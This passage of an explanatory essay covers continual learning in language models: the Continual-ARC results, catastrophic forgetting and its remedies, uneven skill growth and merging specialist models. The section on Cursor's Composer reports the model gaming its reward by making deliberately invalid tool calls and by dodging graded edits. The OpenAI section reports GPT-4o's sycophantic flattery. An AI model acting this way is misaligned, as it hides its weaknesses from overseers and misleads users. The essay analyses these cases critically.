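| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | ARC Prize |

AI systems beat the third edition the fastest. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called it the only general test of agentic intelligence that AI had not yet saturated. By late July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a harness with a perfect score on the public games, though outside developers submit these entries and the games were open to everyone. Astra's results on the less exposed games came out in September.

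ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It had recorded how many actions about 500 members of the public needed. Astra, at its highest setting and with the harness that kept its reasoning, used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the typical person. With the standard harness, it made up an algebraic shorthand as it played, which it used to note where objects were and which moves had to come next.

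So by the end of 2026, AI had mostly overcome this weakness without training on each puzzle, which is evidence against the idea that a model can handle a new rule only if its weights change. But the models' weights had changed a great deal before release, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers had come to aim their training data directly at the earlier editions. Some of the improvement on grids may therefore have come in the familiar way, with developers noticing a weakness and training it away.

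### A test in which the puzzles come back

Lenton and colleagues at Unify, a company that builds agent systems, designed Continual-ARC to test whether solving one puzzle helps with the next, which an ordinary ARC-AGI score doesn't show. Its main version presents 25 puzzles from the first edition of ARC-AGI eight times each, for a total of 200 instances. Each time a puzzle returns, it has a new grid that follows the same rule, so a system can reuse the rule but not its earlier answer. The puzzles return at irregular intervals of up to 141 instances.

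The agent sees only a label identifying the puzzle and one input grid. It can ask for up to eight solved examples and make up to eight wrong attempts, and the program tells it only whether each attempt was correct. Each example or wrong attempt uses one point, and failing the puzzle uses 16. An agent that asks for three examples, makes one mistake and then succeeds uses 4 of its 16 points, or 25%. An agent that remembers the rule can solve the puzzle without using any points.

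After the 200 instances, Lenton and colleagues freeze the learner and give it two tests of 100 grids each. One uses new grids from the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other uses 100 puzzles that the learner has never met. Their measure is like gain, except that it counts costs:

*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀

*U* is the share of the budget that the learner uses, and *U*₀ is the share used by a copy that starts each grid with no memory. If the copy uses 80% and the learner uses 60%, the learner has used a quarter less than the copy, so *S* is 0.25. Using less on familiar puzzles may only mean that the learner has stored their rules, as Colin stored his charts, but to use less on new puzzles it has to get better at solving them.

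Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. In some of them, a stronger model called GLM-5.3 Flash acted as its teacher. These are the shares that Qwen saved:

| What Qwen kept | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| The teacher's notes, with expert guidance | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| The examples it had already paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 |
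| One tested program per puzzle | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Weights trained by the teacher | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The model's guidance was to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it, and run it again when the puzzle returned. Stored programs worked slightly better than trained weights on familiar puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. On new puzzles, only the trained weights produced a clear saving, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.35.

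### Why the notes didn't help

On familiar puzzles, the notes often failed because the harness didn't display the right one. When GLM played for itself, it wrote a rule for each of the 25 puzzles. But the harness displayed only six notes at the start of a session, and it selected them without information about which puzzle would follow. A puzzle with a saved note came back 154 times, and the right note appeared only 40 of those times. GLM used 10.6% of its budget when the right note appeared and 23.7% when it didn't.

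Better instructions fixed much of this for stronger models. With the expert guidance, GLM saved 0.74 on familiar puzzles. GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in three harnesses that had given it no measurable savings as shipped. The models could keep useful notes but mostly needed instructions on what to keep.

On new puzzles, however, GLM's ordinary notes saved only 0.08 over repeated runs, a small but probably real effect, and its guided notes produced no clear saving. To check whether Qwen was failing to open the right files, Lenton and colleagues put everything the teacher had saved, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's prompt at every step. Qwen's saving rose to 0.64 on familiar puzzles, about as much as training achieved, but was 0.02 on new ones.

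A programmer had written the rules of the original training puzzles using a shared library of small functions, for tasks such as filling cells and moving objects. Lenton and colleagues also gave GLM the 131 functions used in the rules of the 25 puzzles, but this saved nothing on new ones. GLM used the functions in fewer than a tenth of its attempts, so this doesn't show that such a library would be useless to a model that used it well.

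A smaller experiment on ARC-AGI-2 showed the same pattern. Stored programs saved Kimi K3.1 Pro 0.92 on familiar puzzles and nothing on new ones. Nobody has yet tried training weights on ARC-AGI-2, so the 0.29 comes only from one small model on the easiest edition.

### What the teacher contributed

In the successful method, Qwen plays and GLM corrects it. At each point in Qwen's game, a program prompts GLM for a reply to the same position, then trains an adapter to make Qwen more likely to give that reply. Unlike Akyürek and colleagues' adapters, this one is kept, and each round of training builds on the one before.

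GLM, the teacher, produced about 21,000 replies from 200 instances, a total of 21 million tokens. That is roughly 240 times as much text as the notes that Lenton and colleagues put in Qwen's prompt, so the comparison between notes and weights is not quite fair. But no prompt could have held all that text, and being able to learn from it is an advantage of training. The training cost about $1,200 in computing time, plus $71 for GLM's replies.

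Attempts to train Qwen with less help failed. In one, Qwen learned only from whether it had solved each puzzle. It won a few games early and then stopped improving, much like the training runs described earlier in which a model almost never succeeded. In another, Qwen saw the teacher's move as a hint and trained itself to act without the hint as it did with it. It often mistook the hint for a move it had already made, learned this error and ended up worse than before.

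GLM, the teacher, could already solve about 94% of the new puzzles in the same harness, while Qwen solved 19% before training and 49% after it. Training passed part of GLM's ability to Qwen. A developer could use this to repair a small model's weak spots, but when even the best models are bad at something, no stronger model can teach it. People could teach it if they had the time to write thousands of corrections.

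Some of Qwen's improvement also had little to do with getting better at puzzles. The untrained model solved about 32% of the new puzzles without a harness, so the harness had been lowering its performance. Its replies were often unreadable to the harness, and on 35% of the puzzles it answered before asking for a single example. After training, it always asked first. Untrained Qwen used about 73% of its budget without a harness. Against that baseline, the trained model's 60% would be a saving of roughly 17%, rather than 29%.

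Even 17% would be useful, and it is a different kind of improvement from anything the notes achieved. Qwen became better at puzzles whose rules it had never seen, as we would expect if the gap were narrowing. Lenton and colleagues also found no measurable forgetting of the old puzzles, which is expected when each round of training can draw on all the earlier games.

The best results in both test-time training and Continual-ARC depended on correct answers. Akyürek and colleagues' model had three solved examples of the exact rule it needed, and Qwen had a teacher that nearly always reached the right answer. Some jobs, such as tidying Patel's transcripts, provide correct answers to train on, but others, such as choosing his clips, don't. Training on the job may therefore improve a model's weak abilities only where someone can supply good examples.

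Lenton and colleagues also tested Qwen only on ARC puzzles. Without knowing whether its coding, arithmetic or writing got better or worse, we can't tell whether its abilities became more even overall.

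## Forgetting and interference when weights keep changing

The small model in Continual-ARC could still solve its old puzzles, but its training could draw on all the earlier games. An agent that trained on its work for years would find it much harder to retain old abilities, and any change to its weights might damage something it could already do. In practice, some abilities decline much more than others, so training that fixes one weakness can create another.

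### Two tasks that share two weights

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different tasks use the same weights. A network with only two weights is enough to show how. Its output is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

In task A, the input is (1, 0.5) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the input is (0.5, 1) and the right answer is −1.

The weights start at (0, 0). To fit a task, the training algorithm moves them in the direction of that task's input, which changes the output fastest, and stops when the output is correct. Fitting task A gives weights of (0.8, 0.4) and an output of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

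With these weights, B's output is 0.8, which is 1.8 too high. Fitting B moves the weights to (0.08, −1.04) and makes B's output exactly −1. But it also changes A's output to 0.08 − 0.52 = −0.44. Nothing in the algorithm prevented this, because B's training didn't include A.

In general, fitting B changes A's output by

*e* × (**a** · **b**) / (**b** · **b**)

Here *e* is −1.8, the correction that B needed. The overlap between the two inputs, **a** · **b**, is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and **b** · **b** is 1.25, so A's output moves by −1.44. If the inputs are perpendicular, the overlap is zero and A's output does not change. For example, if B's input is (−0.5, 1), fitting B gives weights of (1.2, −0.4), and A's output is still 1.

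The network has room for both original tasks, since the weights (2, −2) get both right. It fails because it learned them one after the other. Overlap can also help, which is called transfer. If B's correct output had been 1, learning A would have raised the network's output on B from 0 to 0.8 before any training on B. Training on one of two perpendicular tasks neither harms nor helps the other.

An LLM has billions of weights, but roughly the same formula applies to each small training step if we replace the input with the direction of weight change that alters an output fastest. Training on a new task should therefore do the most damage to abilities that depend on the same weights but require them to change in the opposite direction.

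### Losing the ability to learn

Training on new tasks can make a network forget old ones, but earlier training can also make it worse at learning later tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. For example, many networks contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so the training algorithm gets no signal about how to adjust them. The unit may then output zero permanently. A network that has lost many units this way may still do its old tasks perfectly, so a test for forgetting would miss the problem. Detecting it would require comparing how well the old network and a fresh one learn the same new task.

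In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen says that two common techniques substantially reduce loss of plasticity. Layer normalization rescales the signals inside a network, and weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. Some researchers also think the problem is partly an artifact of experiments that switch abruptly between tasks, whereas most jobs change gradually. Recent experiments on LLMs mostly measure forgetting, and many are probably too short for loss of plasticity to appear.

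### Which abilities fall

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of uneven loss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on undergraduate chemistry questions and tested six other abilities before and after. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct answers written by GPT-4o. Self-distillation, a gentler method, used the same answers in a different way.

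| Test | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry questions (the new task) | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Following instructions | 74.3 | 35.3 | 66.8 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 47.9 | 36.8 | 46.5 |
| Writing code | 65.8 | 54.8 | 68.9 |
| Academic and professional knowledge | 71.7 | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| Predicting everyday events | 62.0 | 55.0 | 60.9 |
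| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 39 points in following instructions but only 7 in academic knowledge, and slightly improved its handling of pronouns. Its lowest score was 32.1 in chemistry before training and 35.3 in following instructions afterwards. Scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the model had more or less replaced one weakness with another. The average of the six older abilities fell by 12 points, which gives little idea of how much worse the model had become at following instructions.

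Instruction following also declined the most when the same model learned other skills. It fell by 24.5 points after fine-tuning on software tool use and by 17.7 points after fine-tuning on medical questions.

Factual knowledge can be just as fragile. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. They then measured how much its score had dropped on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions:

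| What training could change | Drop in score on other facts |
| --- | --- |
| All the weights | 89% |
| A LoRA adapter | 71% |
| A few selected memory entries | 11% |

The model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on these other questions even when training barely changed it. Training could also damage its maths ability. In one run that changed all the weights, the model learned most of the trivia, but its loss on school maths problems rose from about 1.5 to 3.5, meaning it gave the right solutions much lower probability.

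The third method reduces overlap. Lin and colleagues replaced part of the network with a table of a million memory entries, and each token uses only a small fraction of them. For each fact, they trained the 500 entries that the fact used heavily but ordinary text used rarely. A single fact may need even fewer. The model needed changes to only 25 entries to learn that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna.

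*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such tables to already pretrained models and again found little forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning taught the models little and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly taught facts, which an agent could also look up in its notes. Lin and colleagues would like agents to improve at coding this way too, but they haven't shown that it works.

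*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post from May 2026, found a different pattern of loss in several models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests. The models mostly kept their scores for following instructions and academic knowledge, but some became much worse at competition maths, especially the harder problems. This happened even when the replies came from stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitating a weaker model can't be the whole explanation.

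The researchers tentatively attribute the drop in maths performance to an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Qwen models, for instance, normally lay out their maths in a particular format, but they stopped doing so after training on replies from a small Llama model. In another test, a model learned to write in the foreign style only when the prompt contained a certain label, and its maths suffered only when that label was present. The skill was evidently still there, and a little training on the model's own earlier chat replies, which had nothing to do with the maths tests, usually restored most of the lost performance.

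Chemistry training hurt instruction following far more than knowledge, while chat training hurt maths and left instruction following mostly intact. A developer can't safely assume that training will damage abilities related to its subject, or that the next round will damage the same abilities.

### Why some training forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on maths, chemistry and tool use. With reinforcement learning, a model with 3 billion weights improved at the new task while its older abilities stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting, which in maths accompanied even small gains. The paper plots older abilities as a single score, so it shows the overall loss but not which abilities declined.

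To find out why, they trained a tiny network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even picture, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 6. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer, so the network could keep giving the correct answers it already favoured. In one supervised version, the examples labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. This trained the network to stop giving other correct answers, even though the change did not make it more accurate.

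They measured this change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after training. Context distillation uses the same measure for a different comparison. Suppose a network already gives the five even digits equally often. Reinforcement learning has nothing to correct, so the divergence stays at 0. Teaching the network to answer 0 in 96% of cases and each of the other four digits in 1% produces a divergence of about 2.1.

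This divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the tiny network forgot about recognizing pictures of clothes, with an *R*² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect prediction). For the language models, the *R*² was 0.71. The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an *R*² between 0.34 and 0.58 in the tiny network, depending on how distance was measured.

In a tiny network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its examples stayed as close as possible to what the network already did. The content of the examples seems to matter more than the algorithm. Nobody has yet explained why moving further from a model's original behavior does more damage to its other abilities, or tested whether this holds for the largest models.

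Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many jobs provide only examples of good work. Self-distillation tries to get the same benefit from examples. It is a form of context distillation in which the context is a worked answer and the student writes its own attempts. On the tool-use tasks, the model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when shown a worked example, so the model with an example could serve as a good teacher for the model without one.

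When Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach one model three skills in a row, it kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved on. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depended on the model's ability to learn from context. A 3-billion-weight model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did 4 and 7 points better.

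Both methods protect old abilities by keeping the model close to its current behavior, which may limit how much they can fix. Reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from a task the model never solves. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty using self-distillation to teach a model to write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so. Weaknesses that require the largest changes in behavior may therefore be the hardest to fix without forgetting.

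Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, changed the network itself. Their system, Hope, divides its memory into blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt to the current text but soon overwrite what they hold, while slow blocks retain information longer. In one test, models studied material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and then translated both into English. An ordinary model with the material in its context window could learn either language alone, but after it studied both, its performance fell almost to its level from pretraining alone. After studying both, Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's results on each language separately.

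The ordinary model's weights never changed during this test, so interference can also happen in a context window. The test covered only translation, so it didn't measure whether other abilities suffered. Behrouz and colleagues say forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some things to make room for others.

### Lampinen's case that forgetting is no longer the main problem

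Lampinen argues that researchers spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. They mostly studied small networks that learned many tasks from scratch. LLMs are far larger and go through several very different stages of training. If each stage wiped out what the model learned in the one before, training in stages wouldn't work at all.

In larger networks, the updates for different tasks tend to share fewer weights and to be closer to perpendicular. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and it helps more as networks get larger. A skill that seems lost is often still present in the network's earlier layers, so retraining the output layers brings it back. Lampinen thinks today's models are weakest at transfer. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may also come to understand the old ones better. LLMs have trained on a huge number of tasks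 but still can't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as one might hope.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for the first part in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared models before and after nearly 30 training runs of the kind that developers use. They checked each question separately instead of comparing averages, because a model that forgets ten American presidents and learns ten others gets the same score despite the forgetting.

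They also corrected for luck. On questions with *k* options, if accuracy is *a* before training and *a*′ after it, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*′)

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, that is 3% of all questions, even if the model has forgotten nothing.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate and generally lower in larger models, but it was uneven. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, caused the most forgetting in culture and general knowledge, while maths improved. Training base models to reason produced large gains in maths and logic, with moderate losses in knowledge and large ones in culture. Even well-run training can therefore make a model's abilities more uneven, by improving the skills developers train for while weakening others.

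The 2025 experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues seem to contradict the claim about model size. The researchers repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started out better, but none reached high accuracy in chemistry without losing a lot of older ability. The disagreement is most likely due to the training data, since developers use broad mixtures and Shenfeld and colleagues used one narrow subject. An agent that learned from a single firm's invoices would also be training on narrow data, so the reassuring results from developers' own training may not apply to it. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026.

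The evidence mostly supports the claim that lost skills are recoverable. Most of the models that had learned a foreign style quickly regained their skill at competition maths. In the chemistry experiment, extra training towards the original model's behavior on general prompts raised the instruction-following score from 35.3 to 52.9, still well short of 74.3. A 70-billion-weight Llama model also recovered only partly when training had changed all its weights. But recovery helps only if somebody notices the loss, and customers lack the skill until a developer restores it, even if that would take only an afternoon.

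The experiments mostly support Lampinen's view of transfer. In the chemistry table, self-distillation raised the score on the new skill by 38 points, while the average of the six others fell from 65.5 to 64.5. The method prevented most of the damage, but learning chemistry did not improve the model's other abilities overall. Harmon and colleagues also found that further pretraining on code or maths rarely improved performance in other subjects. Instruction tuning did help with maths, but they think it probably made existing knowledge easier to use rather than adding to it.

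Learning does sometimes transfer within a subject. Self-distillation on questions about natural disasters in 2025 taught a model to answer 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. Continual-ARC's trained weights also helped with new puzzles. If learning rarely spreads further than that, solving forgetting would let a model repair gaps in its abilities and keep the repairs, but each gap would still need its own practice.

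### What the remedies cost

Replay, the oldest remedy, mixes earlier examples into the new training. When the two-weight network is trained on A and B in alternation, A's output just after fitting B rises from −0.44 in the first round to 0.08 in the second and 0.96 in the ninth, as the weights approach (2, −2). Replay is the only classic remedy that reaches this solution, because it keeps training the network on both tasks.

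Retraining on old data takes time and storage. An agent that retrained on everything after each of 100 batches of work would process 5,050 batches instead of 100. It can retrain on a sample instead, but it may then lose rare skills. A firm that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't have the original training data, and its customers may not let it keep theirs. A less demanding method uses text that the model wrote itself. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that mixing in such text prevented most of the damage from training on another model's outputs, and the model still learned the intended behavior.

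A second remedy penalizes changes to weights that matter for old tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2016. In the two-weight network, changing *w*₁ affects A's output twice as much as changing *w*₂ by the same amount. Squaring these effects gives importances of 1 and 0.25. Training on B then minimizes

(error on B)² + λ [(change in *w*₁)² + 0.25 (change in *w*₂)²]

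where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

| Training on B | A's output (should be 1) | B's output (should be −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | −0.44 | −1.00 |
| λ = 1 | 0.14 | −0.66 |
| λ = 5 | 0.51 | −0.03 |

The strong penalty saves about half of A, but B has barely reached zero. The penalty holds the weights near their old values, and the solution that works for both tasks is far from those values. Penalizing changes in the model's answers may work better in LLMs, since weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in *RL's Razor*. A simpler precaution is to take smaller training steps. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) found that smaller steps could greatly reduce the damage with similar results on the new task, though they didn't always prevent the damage entirely.

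Giving each task its own adapter avoids the conflict, because learning B can't affect A. But something has to choose the right adapter for each request, and what the model learns in one adapter doesn't help with the others. Adapters are also small, which limits how much they can learn. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. A single adapter that keeps changing can still forget like any other set of weights, as the 71% drop in the trivia experiment shows.

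Averaging the weights of the old and new models would take less compute than any of these, but Harmon and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

Whatever remedy a developer uses against forgetting, they have to keep checking the model's behavior as well as its capabilities. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* also describes models that had learned to behave as intended but could lose that behavior after later training on harmless examples. Their capabilities stayed intact, so a developer who retested only those would have missed the loss.

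## Uneven experience, specialized copies and pooled learning

A model that learns from its work could become more uneven even if it never forgot anything, because it would practice some jobs much more than others. An agent that usually fixes bugs and occasionally plans a wedding will mostly learn about bugs. If customers bring it even more bugs because it has become so good at fixing them, it will keep getting the most practice at its strongest skill.

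This argument has four premises:

1. People mostly give AI work that it already does well.
2. That work also tends to show clearly whether it succeeded.
3. An agent improves most where it gets the most practice with clear results.
4. Improvement in one area spreads little to others.

The experiments on forgetting mostly support the fourth premise, since training on one subject rarely helped with others. The third is true only up to a point, because practice has diminishing returns. Suppose an agent fixes bugs and plans weddings, and receives 16 bugs for every wedding. At either job, it gets 40% wrong after 1,000 attempts, and its error rate falls by 20% each time its experience of that job doubles. By the time it has planned 1,000 weddings, it has fixed 16,000 bugs and gets only 16% of them wrong, so the gap is 24 percentage points. After 8,000 weddings and 128,000 bugs, it gets 20% and 8%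 wrong, and the gap has halved to 12 points.

Unequal practice therefore opens a gap, but the weaker skill later partly catches up if the agent can learn from both jobs. If the agent can't tell whether a wedding went well, it keeps getting 40% of weddings wrong, and the gap grows to 32 points. In this example, unclear results do more lasting harm than too little practice.

### What people use AI for

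The first premise can be tested with usage data. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical work made up roughly 30% of Claude's use but 4% of US jobs. Management made up 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs. Per worker, computing gets about 13 times as much use as management. Construction, food preparation and other physical work are also under-represented.

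Managers were 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, so they do use Claude, but they seem to use it mostly for tasks other than managing. Many respondents said AI lacks judgment and management ability. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, perhaps because they rely more on knowledge that is hard to put into words. The respondents were frequent users, not a cross-section of workers, but their answers fit the premise that people don't give AI the work they expect it to do badly.

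It is less clear whether use is becoming more concentrated. According to the March edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026), the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Casual users were joining, and some coding was moving to the API, which developers use to connect Claude to their own software. In the API, the share of traffic from the ten most common tasks rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026.

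A study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives some evidence that strong areas aren't leaving the rest behind. Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over seven months, with increases in almost every kind of work. New models came out during those months, though, so the study doesn't show what learning from use would do.

These figures show where Claude's practice would come from if it learned from use, though they don't measure any learning by Claude. The March edition does suggest that users learn. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or about 4 points higher after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and other factors. Some of that difference may be due to disappointed users leaving, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.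 But if people get better at using AI with practice, even a model that doesn't learn from use will give its best results where people use it most.

### A coding model that trains on its users

Coding has both plentiful work and visible results, and one company already trains on them around the clock. Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer. In a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop that takes about five hours:

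1. Programmers use the current version of Composer, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything they cover.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the loop starts again.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, but they could add up if a company can repeat them several times a week.

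Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy and that the model needs large batches of data to make progress. A popular coding tool can supply enough data, but a job that comes up ten times a day could not. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms, similarly contrasts a model that summarizes documents, which sees thousands of examples, with an employee, who may receive an instruction once and have to follow it from then on.

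Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began making invalid requests deliberately so the failures wouldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward to fix this after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits.

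Both tricks helped the model avoid being graded on the work it found hardest. Without the fixes, the training data would have contained fewer and fewer examples of the model's weaknesses, while the model's record looked better. An agent that can influence which of its jobs are graded may therefore widen the gap between its stronger and weaker skills.

### When users reward the wrong thing

A programmer who keeps an edit has often run the code first, but in other work users may react long before they know whether the answer was good. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

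The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI didn't determine how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

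OpenAI's tests before release hadn't caught the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

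This was an ordinary batch update rather than continual learning, but a system that learned continually from ratings would have the same problem, and its developers would have less time to notice it. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the flattery. In that time, a loop that updates a model every five hours could release 14 more versions. The agent Patel describes, which gets a thumbs up or down after a week at work, could have this problem too. The ratings might make it better at tasks whose results a user can check within the week, but only more agreeable on the others.

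### Specialists that feed a common model

The example so far has been one model that does every kind of work. A developer could instead let separate copies each learn one job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel passes on a suggestion from Beren Millidge that combines the two approaches. Agents with a shared general core would learn specialized jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches by distillation.

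Pooling experience across copies could make up for slow learning. A reader of Patel's essay imagined a collective that needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but has tens of thousands of copies gathering it. With 20,000 copies, it would learn in about two and a half weeks what a person learns in a year. The reader added that this wouldn't work for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

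Patel expects diminishing returns from adding more copies. The first 1,000 consulting agents would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He guesses that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies. If 40% of consulting jobs go wrong with one agent's experience, and each doubling of the number of agents cuts mistakes by a fifth, the failure rate would be about 4.3% with 1,000 agents and 3.5% with 2,000.

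Rare events are an exception. If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of meeting a certain kind of fraud in a year, there is less than a 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents will meet it that year, but among a million agents about 100 will. Because of diminishing returns, the next thousand copies would also teach a shared model more if they did neglected work. But customers decide which work the copies do, and they have no reason to choose work that would make the model's abilities more even. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes the related point that adding successful Claude Code sessions to the next model's training every month might produce very powerful coding agents without producing continual learning.

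### Conflicting lessons and private ones

Lessons from different firms can contradict each other. The flour mill's agent learns to divide invoice amounts by 100, and every other client's agent learns not to. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Su calls companies "micro-worlds" and notes that two firms can set up the same software differently. Su argues that companies vary and change too much for one model to absorb them all. The obvious compromise is to keep the mill's rule in its own notes and pool only general lessons, such as checking the units before adding up invoices, but this still requires a way to tell which lessons are general.

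Many of the best lessons are also private. A law firm may not be allowed to share its clients' documents, and it won't want its negotiating methods to turn up in a rival's agent. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study how people used Claude, through a system that hid the raw conversations. The pilot still left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. If similar limits applied to training, a shared model would learn mainly from consumers, and its abilities would lean towards consumer tasks.

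Pooling spreads bad lessons as well as good ones. An attacker who convinced one agent that a supplier had changed its bank account could fool every agent that inherited the lesson. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could also spread between copies in this way.

### Experiments on merging specialists

Some developers already merge models as part of training. DeepSeek built its V4 models by training experts in separate domains and then combining them into one model. Two papers from November 2026 show how well this can work and where it fails.

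Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, started with five specialists that they had trained from the same vision-language model. They averaged the specialists' changes to the weights, then briefly trained the result by distillation, with the specialist in each subject as its teacher. The table shows each model's average score across the five subjects and its largest shortfall from the best specialist in any one of them, calculated from the paper's scores:

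| Model | Average score | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 58.1 | 28.4 (finding things on screens) |
| Science and maths specialist | 56.0 | 63.8 (finding things on screens) |
| Picture questions specialist | 59.8 | 23.0 (documents and charts) |
| Documents and charts specialist | 68.4 | 5.1 (picture questions) |
| Screen specialist | 67.5 | 5.5 (picture questions) |
| Physical space specialist | 59.4 | 22.3 (science and maths) |
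| Averaged weights only | 67.6 | 5.4 (science and maths) |
| Averaged, then trained | 69.8 | 1.9 (science and maths) |

Training the science specialist cut its score on screens from 51.3 to 15.9, an extreme case of interference between tasks. Merging the specialists undid that damage and kept most of each one's improvement. The merged model had more even scores and a higher average than any of the specialists. Two of the specialists already had fairly even scores because they had first trained on several subjects.

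Averaging works less well when the specialists have changed more. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, merged six specialists that had gone through much heavier training, including one for business tasks that take many steps of tool use. Specialization had raised the average score across the six areas from 70.1 to 73.7. Simply averaging the weights kept 24.1% of that gain and left the model worse than the original at general reasoning and at the business tasks. Their full method kept 97.0% of the gain.

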